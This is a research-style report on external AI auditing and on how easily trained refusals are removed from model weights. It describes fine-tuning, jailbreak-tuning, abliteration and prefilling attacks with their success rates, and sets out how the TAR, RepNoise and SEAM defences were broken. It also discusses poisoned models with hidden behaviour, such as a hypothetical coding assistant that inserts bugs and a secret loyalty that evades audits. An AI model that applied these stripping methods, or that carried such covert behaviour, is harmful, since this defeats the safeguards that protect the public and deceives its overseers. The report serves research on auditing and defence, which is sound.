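# External Auditing and Tamper Resistance of AI Value Safeguards

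## What do auditors and defenders each need, and where could they conflict?

In external auditing, people outside an AI company examine the company and its models. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards persist, or are hard to remove, when someone alters the model itself. Auditors ask for access to the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, because conversation with the model reveals only part of what it can do. Defenders, meaning the developer's security staff and anyone else responsible for keeping the safeguards in place, want as few people as possible to have that access, because anyone who holds the weights can also change them. Whether these aims conflict depends on what "access" means and which kind of tampering defenders are worried about.

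### Weights and value safeguards

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, describes how training sets these weights. During pre-training, the developer runs the network over billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. It includes *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones.

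Refusals come mostly from post-training. A developer can train a model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it declines such requests in general, including many that were not in the examples. Some developers also write down principles for the model to follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new "constitution" for them in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, both to produce synthetic examples and to rank the model's responses, and that it contains hard constraints such as a ban on help with biological weapons. A *value safeguard* is a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests or to follow stated principles, intended to keep the model's behaviour acceptable.

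A commercial chatbot usually has other protections, such as a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Because a filter is separate software, a person who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this trivial. A value safeguard can't be removed this way because it isn't a separate file.

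Safety may not occupy a distinct region of a model's weights. To refuse a request for a poison recipe, the model must first recognize that the request concerns a poison, which takes much the same knowledge of language and chemistry as answering it would. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for a distinct safety region by running four published methods for finding one on ten different collections of harmful requests. They calculated an overlap score by dividing the number of components a method identified with all ten collections by the number it identified with at least one. A fixed region would score 1. In most settings the score fell between 0.28 and 0.72, and in one extreme case it was 0.01. For one of the four methods, they could not reproduce the original results at all. The scores dropped further when they removed components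 that also matter for harmless tasks, for example from 0.29 to 0.18 with one method on a Llama 2 model.

These were small models, of 13 billion parameters at most, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a better method might find a stable region. But *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It found that the directions in the weights with the strongest effect on behaviour raised usefulness and harmfulness together. This is a problem for defenders because, on present evidence, nobody can lock the "safety part" of a model and hand over the rest, and anyone who can change the weights can also change the safeguards.

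### What auditors ask for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two jobs an audit can do. Verification settles whether a particular claim by the developer is true, and evaluation measures the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. The paper argues that both need information that the public does not have. Readers can rarely tell from a published test result exactly what conditions the company ran the test under, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings. The company is also racing to release the product that its own safety staff must judge, which is a reason not to leave the judgement to it alone.

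How much an outside auditor can check depends on their access to the model. With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, since the outputs come from the actual system rather than a description of it. Auditors can find failures this way, but there are far too many possible inputs to try, so they cannot show that no failures exist without further assumptions.

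*White-box access* is the ability to examine or compute with the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it produces while processing an input) and its gradients (which indicate how a small change to a weight or an input would change a result). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *outside-the-box access* for access to what surrounds the model: code, training data, documentation, internal test results and staff.

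Papers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues' paper on audits counts fine-tuning among the white-box techniques. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data one level lower, in grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines white-box access as possession of the weights, the training data and the pipeline that produced the model, much of which would otherwise count as outside-the-box. Two people who disagree about whether auditors should have "white-box access" could therefore have quite different arrangements in mind. One might picture a researcher running a test on the developer's servers, and the other an outsider taking away a copy of the model.

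### Four powers

It helps to consider what a person can do with a model rather than how they are labeled. Four powers matter here: querying the model, reading or computing with its internals, keeping a copy, and changing the version that other people use. A person can have some of these powers without the others.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 let customers compute with the model's internals to some extent without giving them the weights. Customers could train a variant on their own data, but their changes did not affect the model everyone else used. Casper and colleagues' paper on audits generalises this arrangement as "de facto white-box access", in which an auditor can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. The paper's summary of techniques lists about a dozen ways to test or study a model itself, all of which are possible with this access. The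 only addition it lists for full white-box access is copying the parameters.

| Power | What it gives an auditor | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Evidence of how the actual system behaves, on the inputs tried | A place to hunt for prompts that get past the safeguards, though the developer can watch and cut off access |
| Reading or computing with its internals | Stronger stress tests, study of internal mechanisms, trial fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities | Knowledge of weak points, clues to the model's design and, at worst, enough to reconstruct some of the weights |
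| Keeping a copy | Tests that anyone on the team can repeat at any time, without the developer's cooperation | Unlimited attempts to strip the safeguards, no filter or monitoring, and a file to pass on |
| Changing the version others use | Nothing that an inspection requires | A chance to degrade the model, or to plant hidden behaviour in a product that many people trust |

Trial fine-tuning is the entry most likely to mislead, because the auditor deliberately removes a model's safeguards to see what it would do if it didn't refuse. The auditor does this on a scratch copy, however. If that copy stays on the developer's machines and the developer deletes it afterwards, the public model is unchanged and nobody has taken a copy.

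However, giving an evaluator one of these powers can partly give them another. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words, which evaluators often request, can reveal details of its size and architecture. In their paper on audits, Casper and colleagues warn that a recipient might be able to use certain combinations of weights and activations to rebuild parameters the developer withheld. An evaluator with only the power to compute could therefore gradually obtain a copy of the model. *Structured access*, meaning controlled use of a model for stated purposes without handing over the weights, is meant to prevent this.

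Outside-the-box access (documents and interviews) has no row in the table because it gives no direct power over the model, but it can still help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues note that a full account of a company's safety measures might include its filter thresholds and its collection of adversarial prompts, and either would be useful to someone planning to get around those measures.

### Two kinds of tampering

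*Tampering* here means changing a model's weights or internal activations, not just prompting it. People do this in two quite different situations.

In one case, a user strips the safeguards from a private copy. The usual target is an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, where developers share such models, for versions whose safety training somebody had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 copies repackaged in compressed formats that run more easily on ordinary hardware. These figures count repositories, not distinct models, and do not measure how much harm anyone did with them. They show that stripping is routine and that taking down an original leaves its copies in circulation.

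Publishing a model's weights makes this kind of tampering worse because anyone can then get a private copy, and nobody can recall the model afterward. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* contrasts this with a closed model, which people can reach only through the developer's interface and which the developer can update, restrict or withdraw. The problem extends to highly capable systems, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones.

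In the other situation, an insider or intruder secretly alters a model that many people rely on. The users do not want to lose the safeguards and do not know that anything has happened. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They describe a hypothetical coding assistant in 2028 whose training data a foreign intelligence service has poisoned. The assistant writes sound code for most customers but inserts subtle, exploitable bugs when it detects signs of an American software project. Millions of engineers adopt it, and nine months pass before the developer finds out. A *secret loyalty* is a more flexible form of the same threat. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes it as a model covertly promoting one party's interests while appearing to operate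 normally.

A real but simpler case of secret alteration came to light on 14 May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other things. An xAI employee had altered it without authorisation, as the Associated Press reported in *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial politics was ‘unauthorized’* (2025). The change had bypassed the company's normal review, but users of the social network X noticed the odd replies the same day and shared screenshots, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025). xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, so that the public could review each change, according to a company statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon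 Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

Here openness helped the defenders. Many people could see and compare the outputs, and later they could read the instructions too. But the employee had changed only the prompt, not the weights, so this was not tampering in the strict sense, and it was easy to catch because a prompt is a few paragraphs of plain text. Banerjee and Aarne stress that poisoned training data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model, and a behaviour that appears only under rare conditions will show up in few screenshots. Publishing a model's weights would help expose such a hidden change only if somebody had a way to find it in them.

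Stripping and secret alteration call for different protections. Tamper resistance protects against stripping, and it comes in degrees. In their paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only try to make the job "sufficiently onerous". Protecting against secret alteration requires *integrity*, which is assurance that the model in use is the approved one, unaltered. A model can have either property without the other. Every download of an open-weight model might match the official release exactly, which is perfect integrity, even though its safeguards could be removed in an afternoon. Conversely, a model's safeguards might be very hard to remove, but an intruder could still swap in a different model.

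At many companies, the same defender will worry about both stripping and hidden loyalties, and these threats can call for different levels of auditor access. The risk of stripping is a reason to keep outsiders away from the weights. But a defender worried about a hidden loyalty may want someone to examine them, and Banerjee and Aarne list analysis of the weights among their four defences of integrity.

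### A testable question

The worry is that inspecting a model's safeguards makes them easier to remove. To make this testable, consider a closed model, whose weights outsiders do not already have. Let *p*₀ be the probability that, within a year, someone obtains a working version without the safeguards and uses it, given that no outsider inspects the model. Let *p*ₖ be the same probability given that an auditor receives access of kind *k*, which might be queries alone, computation on the developer's servers, a full copy of the model, or the training records. The dispute is about *p*ₖ − *p*₀, which may well differ greatly between kinds of access, so a single verdict on all access would hide those differences.

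Secret alteration needs a separate comparison, between the chance that a hidden change to the deployed model goes unnoticed with the inspection and the chance without it. In this case, inspection might lower the chance.

Researchers can't observe these chances directly, because there are few leading models and no one can repeat the same year. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much effort a skilled attacker needs to remove the safeguards with and without the material an audit would yield, or how often auditors in other industries have leaked what they saw. The practical questions are which kinds of inspection make removal more likely, by how much, and what could prevent that increase while still letting auditors learn what they came to learn.

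## How easily are safeguards removed once someone holds the weights?

Researchers have known since 2023 that a little extra training can undo a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. Developers had trained both chat models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, made GPT-3.5 Turbo go along with nearly any harmful request.

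Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary, harmless examples, as a business might do to adapt a chatbot to its own work. This also weakened refusals, though less, so fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard even when nobody intends it to. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen the examples that customers upload, but nobody screens what people do with weights on their own machines.

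### Why so little training is enough

Refusal training changes what a model does more than what it knows. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that a model has already absorbed a good deal of harmful knowledge by the end of pre-training, so an attacker who fine-tunes it often only needs to stop it refusing. This is much easier than teaching a model chemistry or programming, which helps explain why ten examples could be enough to remove refusals.

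Fine-tuning on harmless data probably weakens refusals because the new examples contain few requests that call for one. Little in the training rewards refusing, so the weights that matter for refusals can shift along with the rest.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and found in each a single direction that largely controlled whether the model refused. A model's activations at any one point in processing a request are a list of thousands of numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern of change across them. Suppressing the refusal direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

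This may be consistent with the work of Li and colleagues, who searched models' weights for a distinct safety region and found no stable one. The knowledge that goes into a refusal could be spread across the whole network while the resulting decision still passes through the activations as something close to a single signal. If so, an attacker only has to block that signal, while a defender has to protect everything that produces it.

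Kuo and colleagues edited this signal out of one layer of a small Llama model and tracked the model's activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Before the model began to answer, the activations for the two groups were easy to tell apart. As it wrote, the activations for the harmful prompts it complied with drifted towards those of the harmless group. The model refused every harmful prompt whose activations stayed apart, but it also refused several whose activations had drifted. Either refusal depends on more than this signal, or editing one layer left part of the signal in place.

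### A common test for tampering

For several years, researchers tested tampering on different models with different methods and scores, so it was hard to compare how well the models resisted it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, built a common test and ran it on 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary releases, and the other five were versions of a single Llama model that various researchers had hardened against attack.

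Each model went through nine kinds of tampering:

- harmless fine-tuning, to imitate accidents, in two forms: one adjusts all the weights, and a cheaper one trains a small set of added weights
- fine-tuning on harmful examples, in the same two forms
- fine-tuning on harmful examples in a second language
- three varieties of "jailbreak-tuning", where the harmful examples also include wording of the kind people use to talk chatbots out of refusing
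- a method that leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal representation of a prompt while it runs

The outcome of fine-tuning depends on choices such as how long to train, and an attacker who gets a poor result can try again. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, using search software to vary the settings. The exception was the method that does not change the weights, which took seven to eight times as much computing per run, so they used one fixed group of settings for it. Its comparatively mild effects on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters may be partly due to the lack of a search.

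They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that comes with a scoring method. A judge, in this case another language model, reads each answer and decides whether the model refused. It also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. Let *r* be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let *s* and *c* be the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

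score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c*) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and a detailed, persuasive answer scores close to 1. The model's overall score is the average across all requests, so a score of 0.74 does not mean it complied 74% of the time. After malicious tampering, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an overall score of 0.85. It still refused about one request in ten, and its answers averaged about 4.8 out of 5 on both ratings.

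Heavy fine-tuning can make a model answer any request but also make its answers worse. In one case, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning on which random guessing would score about 10%. Such a model is of little use to an attacker, so for each pairing, Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful result among the trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score. For example, a model that started at 45% had to keep at least 40.5%.

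### Results on 21 models

None of the 21 models, including the hardened versions, withstood tampering. Each scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under the kind of tampering that worked best on it. Among ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, these worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

An attacker does not need to choose the method well, either. The six kinds of training on harmful examples averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across all 21 models. One variety of jailbreak-tuning worked best on 14 of them, but plain harmful fine-tuning was only slightly less effective.

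Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage, though it still raised harmfulness. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds, compared with 0.85 after the malicious ones. The 0.35 probably overstates what an honest developer should expect, because the search software was set to find the most harmful outcome in each batch of trials. But a developer who customizes a model without retesting its refusals can't know how much the fine-tuning weakened them.

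Post-training had opposite effects in two of the families. Hossain and colleagues scored the results a second time with a different judge, a smaller model trained for the purpose, and its scores show the pattern at every size:

| Model | Average harmfulness after malicious tampering, base version | The same, post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
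| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The separate ratings suggest that post-trained Llama scored worse than its base version in this table because post-training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones, rather than because its safety training backfired. At 8 billion parameters, both Llama versions refused 10% of requests after tampering, but the post-trained one gave slightly better answers. Qwen's apparent benefit from safety training comes partly from more refusals and partly from harmful answers of slightly lower quality. At 4 billion parameters, the post-trained version refused 15% of requests and the base version 9%.

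Because these scores reflect both willingness and competence, they also make small models look safer than they are. With the first judge, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84, although they refused at nearly the same rate. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were poorer. Mistral's post-trained model already scored 0.64 before tampering, so its worst-case score of 0.90 partly reflects how weak its safeguards were to begin with.

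The exact scores depend on the judge. After malicious tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 with the first judge and 0.76 with the second, and 0.74 is not a natural threshold of danger. The overall conclusion is the same with either judge.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on two larger models, with 30 trials each. After harmful fine-tuning that trained only a small set of added weights, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter version. Under the strongest variety of jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88, almost the same as the smaller model's 0.89. These results are weak evidence about large models in general, but they give no reason to think that size protects them.

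The limit on lost ability also has a weakness. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for several other skills. When a tampered model's score on it fell by at least 10%, its scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores did not track changes on a test of biology research skills at all. A tampered model could therefore stay within the limit whether or not it had lost the skill that a would-be bioterrorist most needs. Finding out requires testing dangerous abilities directly, as OpenAI did with deliberately tampered versions of its gpt-oss models. The study also covers only trained refusals, not models that never learned the dangerous material.

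Even with these gaps, the results matter for closed models as well as open ones. A closed model's refusals may work well against people who can only talk to it, but they would probably give little protection if the weights leaked. Preventing misuse would therefore depend almost entirely on keeping the weights secure.

### Tampering without any training

The nine kinds of tampering in the benchmark do not include two of the easiest ways around a safeguard. One, which practitioners call *abliteration*, is to edit the refusal direction described above out of the model. The other is *prefilling*, in which the user writes the opening words of the model's answer, as if it had already agreed to help, and the model continues from there. Prefilling changes neither weights nor activations, so it is closer to prompting than to tampering. But people who run their own copy can always do it, whereas a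 company that serves a model can choose not to offer it.

Kuo and colleagues tried both on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and on small Qwen and Gemma models. They tested each model in its ordinary version and with two added defences, TAR and SEAM, which other researchers had designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. TAR simulates such attacks during training so that the model will still refuse harmful requests after a real one. SEAM links harmful and useful abilities so that harmful fine-tuning makes the model useless for other tasks. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each range covers three standard prompt sets.

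| Version of the model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 5–13% | 10–20% | 85–97% |
| With SEAM | 0–2% | 6–10% | 73–96% |
| With TAR | 4–29% | 9–27% | 26–62% |

SEAM did almost nothing to stop abliteration. This is probably because the defence takes effect only when someone trains the model on harmful material, and abliteration involves no training.

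TAR seems to have held up better, but it is hard to say by how much. For one collection of prompts, Kuo and colleagues report a success rate of 33% in their main results and 77% in a later breakdown of what appears to be the same attack.

They also counted success generously. They made up to 96 variants of the edit and counted a prompt as broken if any variant produced a harmful answer. A single variant chosen at random succeeded only 4% to 5% of the time against SEAM. But ten variants chosen for their success on a separate set of prompts achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate of the full set. So the attack takes some trial and error, but far less than a search through 96 variants.

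Larger models were not safer here either. On one collection of prompts, abliteration succeeded against the ordinary Llama models 68% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 59% at 3 billion and 85% at 8 billion. Prefilling, however, worked less well on the 8-billion-parameter model than on the smaller two. Combining the two attacks made the biggest difference at 3 billion parameters, where it raised the success rate against SEAM from 41% with abliteration alone to 80%.

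*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for three other models: Qwen3.5-9B, the 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destruct defence. Researchers used two kinds of attack, one combining malicious standing instructions with prefilling and the other suppressing refusals inside the model. Harmful answers rose substantially. SafeLM is the most interesting case because its developers had built safety into its pre-training, rather than relying only on refusal training added later.

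These results weaken any claim of tamper resistance based only on fine-tuning tests. Fine-tuning is the more powerful attack, because it can also teach a model new things, but it takes more work. Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try the easier methods first. They propose training models directly against abliteration, which reduced the success of these attacks by 10% to 20% in their tests but left much of the problem unsolved. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that developers test prompts, internal representations and weights before releasing a model.

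The omission matters less for TamperBench's main finding, because its worst-case score is the highest across all methods tried. Adding another method could raise that score but not lower it.

### Stripped models in circulation

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from fairly small models. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is much more capable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, and found that it could build working cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. That range should not be read as a measure of weight tampering alone. But in a separate set of tests from the same work, reported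 by the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions.

Few people need to remove safeguards themselves, because others have already posted models without them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". The last tag refers to Heretic, a free tool that removes safety training. One uploader offers an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 and advertises that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone is a different matter.

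Taking such models down is difficult partly because their purpose is often unclear. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had labelled for offensive cyber operations. Other models without safeguards from the same uploader stayed up, and the company did not explain why. As Stokel-Walker notes, a model whose safeguards have been removed was not necessarily designed for attacks.

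The total of 6,500 is based on labels that uploaders chose, which do not show whether the removal worked or whether the model is still useful. It may include many slightly different versions of one popular model, and it excludes private copies. 10a Labs used a different method for its earlier count, so the two totals cannot be compared to calculate a rate of growth.

It is unclear from either count who downloads these models or why. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Weidmann has an obvious interest in saying so, but Woodward also accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, since nobody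 can control a model after its release.

How much harm a model could do without its safeguards depends on its abilities, and those of open models are rising. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Someone who removes the safeguards from the best open model today therefore gets roughly the cyber abilities that leading companies were selling, with safeguards, about half a year ago.

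Linking that ability to actual damage takes a different kind of evidence. Investigators would need to identify the model used in an attack, establish that someone had removed its safeguards, and have some reason to think the attack would otherwise have failed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reconsiders the danger of open models after "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities. The wave is consistent with AI making attacks easier, but it does not show which models people used to find or exploit the vulnerabilities. Attackers can also use ordinary models that never refused such requests, or trick a closed model into helping.

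## Can a model be trained so that its safeguards survive changes to its weights?

Nobody can stop people from fine-tuning a model they have downloaded, so researchers have tried to build models on which harmful fine-tuning doesn't work. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Within months other researchers had broken it, mostly by repeating the paper's tests with small changes.

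### How TAR works

At each step of fine-tuning, the software processes a batch of examples, calculates which direction to move the weights to improve the model's performance on those examples, and moves the weights by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. An attacker often needs only a few dozen steps to undo a safeguard. In TAR, the developer repeatedly runs such attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they stop working.

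Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR mainly to restrict dangerous knowledge rather than to protect refusals. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it to scramble its activations on text about a hazardous field, such as biosecurity, so that it answered questions about that field hardly better than chance. A little fine-tuning would normally reverse this. To make it last, they repeated the following loop 750 times:

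1. Copy the current weights and attack the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning on examples meant to bring the knowledge back. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become and calculate which change to the weights would make it safer, averaging over several different attacks.
3. Measure how well the unattacked model still handles harmless text.
4. Discard the copies and adjust the original weights slightly to improve both measurements. This is the outer loop.

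In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimize

*a* × (average over attacks *A* of *S*(*A*(θ))) + *b* × *R*(θ)

*A*(θ) is the model's weights after attack *A*. *S* is high when the attacked model is unsafe, *R* is high when the unattacked model has lost ability, and *a* and *b* set how much each counts (4 and 1 for biosecurity). *R* is the sum of the model's error in predicting harmless text and the squared distance between its activations on that text and its activations before the loop began. This keeps the model's internal processing of harmless text roughly unchanged.

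Calculating exactly how a small change to the starting weights carries through a 64-step attack would take a great deal of computation. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It finds the change that would improve the attacked weights and applies the same change to the original ones.

How well this works depends heavily on the choice of *S*. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose *S* to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of each simulated attack and then fell, and the attack succeeded. They did better by training for high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads probability evenly over possible next words. The attacker's progress then stalled throughout the simulated attack.

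### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option questions in biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to the dangerous material rather than the material itself, and guessing would score 25%. The researchers attacked each model in up to 26 ways, by default with 500 steps of fine-tuning.

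| Field | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, on average | Other subjects, undefended | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

With the best rival method in biosecurity, attacks brought the score back to 61.3% on average, so 35.2% was a large improvement. But the model's scores in unrelated subjects fell by about 11 percentage points on average.

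TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals, which are the value safeguards in question here. After five kinds of attack, an ordinary refusal-trained Llama complied with an average of 72.5% of harmful test prompts, and the TAR version complied with 63.9%. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Tamirisa and colleagues did not claim protection against attackers who only write prompts, or against attackers who can pay for a sizeable fraction of the model's original training. They also reported that protection was uneven against attacks that train a small set of added weights, and against attacks that use learning rates unlike those in TAR's simulated attacks.

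### Other approaches

*Noising* methods change how a model represents harmful material. RepNoise, the main example, trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

*Circuit breakers*, also called representation rerouting, work similarly. The developer trains the model so that its activations on harmful inputs point at right angles to its original ones, and the later layers no longer respond as they did before. The method's main purpose was to defend against prompts that trick a model into complying, but researchers have also tested it against fine-tuning.

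Self-degrading models, such as those trained with SEAM, become useless under harmful fine-tuning. SEAM trains the model until harmful fine-tuning and useful training would push its weights in opposing directions, so each step towards harmful behaviour also reduces the model's general competence.

RepNoise, SEAM and TAR, unlike circuit breakers, all assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues got around SEAM, and less often TAR, without fine-tuning.

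### What happened when other people ran the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed check of these defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They attacked the defended models that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had released, staying within each method's stated limits.

Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise with the original code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples, which the original code had presented in the same order every time. They ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 under the same attack.

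TAR also failed when attacks were repeated. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third restored the biosecurity score only to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, and the best run of each passed 60%, close to the original model's score. The published figures fell within the range they observed, so the developers had not misreported their results but had run an unpredictable attack too few times. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), a master's-level study from MIT, found the same inconsistency in TAR. Identical attacks succeeded from some starting points and failed from others, though TAR was still better than no defence.

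The attacks tended to fail in the same way. The first few fine-tuning steps on a TAR model produced very large gradients, which changed the weights drastically and often broke the model before the attack could succeed. An attacker can avoid this by starting with tiny steps and gradually enlarging them, a routine practice called warmup. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warmup from 30 steps to 100 and gradually lowered the learning rate afterwards. With these changes, the attack largely restored the model's score every time.

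The testers also doubted that either method removes knowledge. If a model has lost some knowledge, training it on something else shouldn't bring that knowledge back. Yet fine-tuning the TAR model on harmless biology text, which its developers had wanted it to remember, restored most of its hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples brought back much of its harmful behaviour. An early version of the TAR model scored above 45% on the biosecurity questions without any attack, once the testers put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but responded badly to harmless biology questions.

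An average over many attacks can hide a weakness to some of them, and it matters little to an attacker, who can try several and keep the one that works. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps, but 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. The revised paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

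In their paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues find the same gap across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. Examples and steps are different units, because each step uses a whole batch of examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples. The comparison therefore overstates the gap in some cases, but this doesn't affect TAR's drop from 5,000 steps to hundreds, since both figures are in steps.

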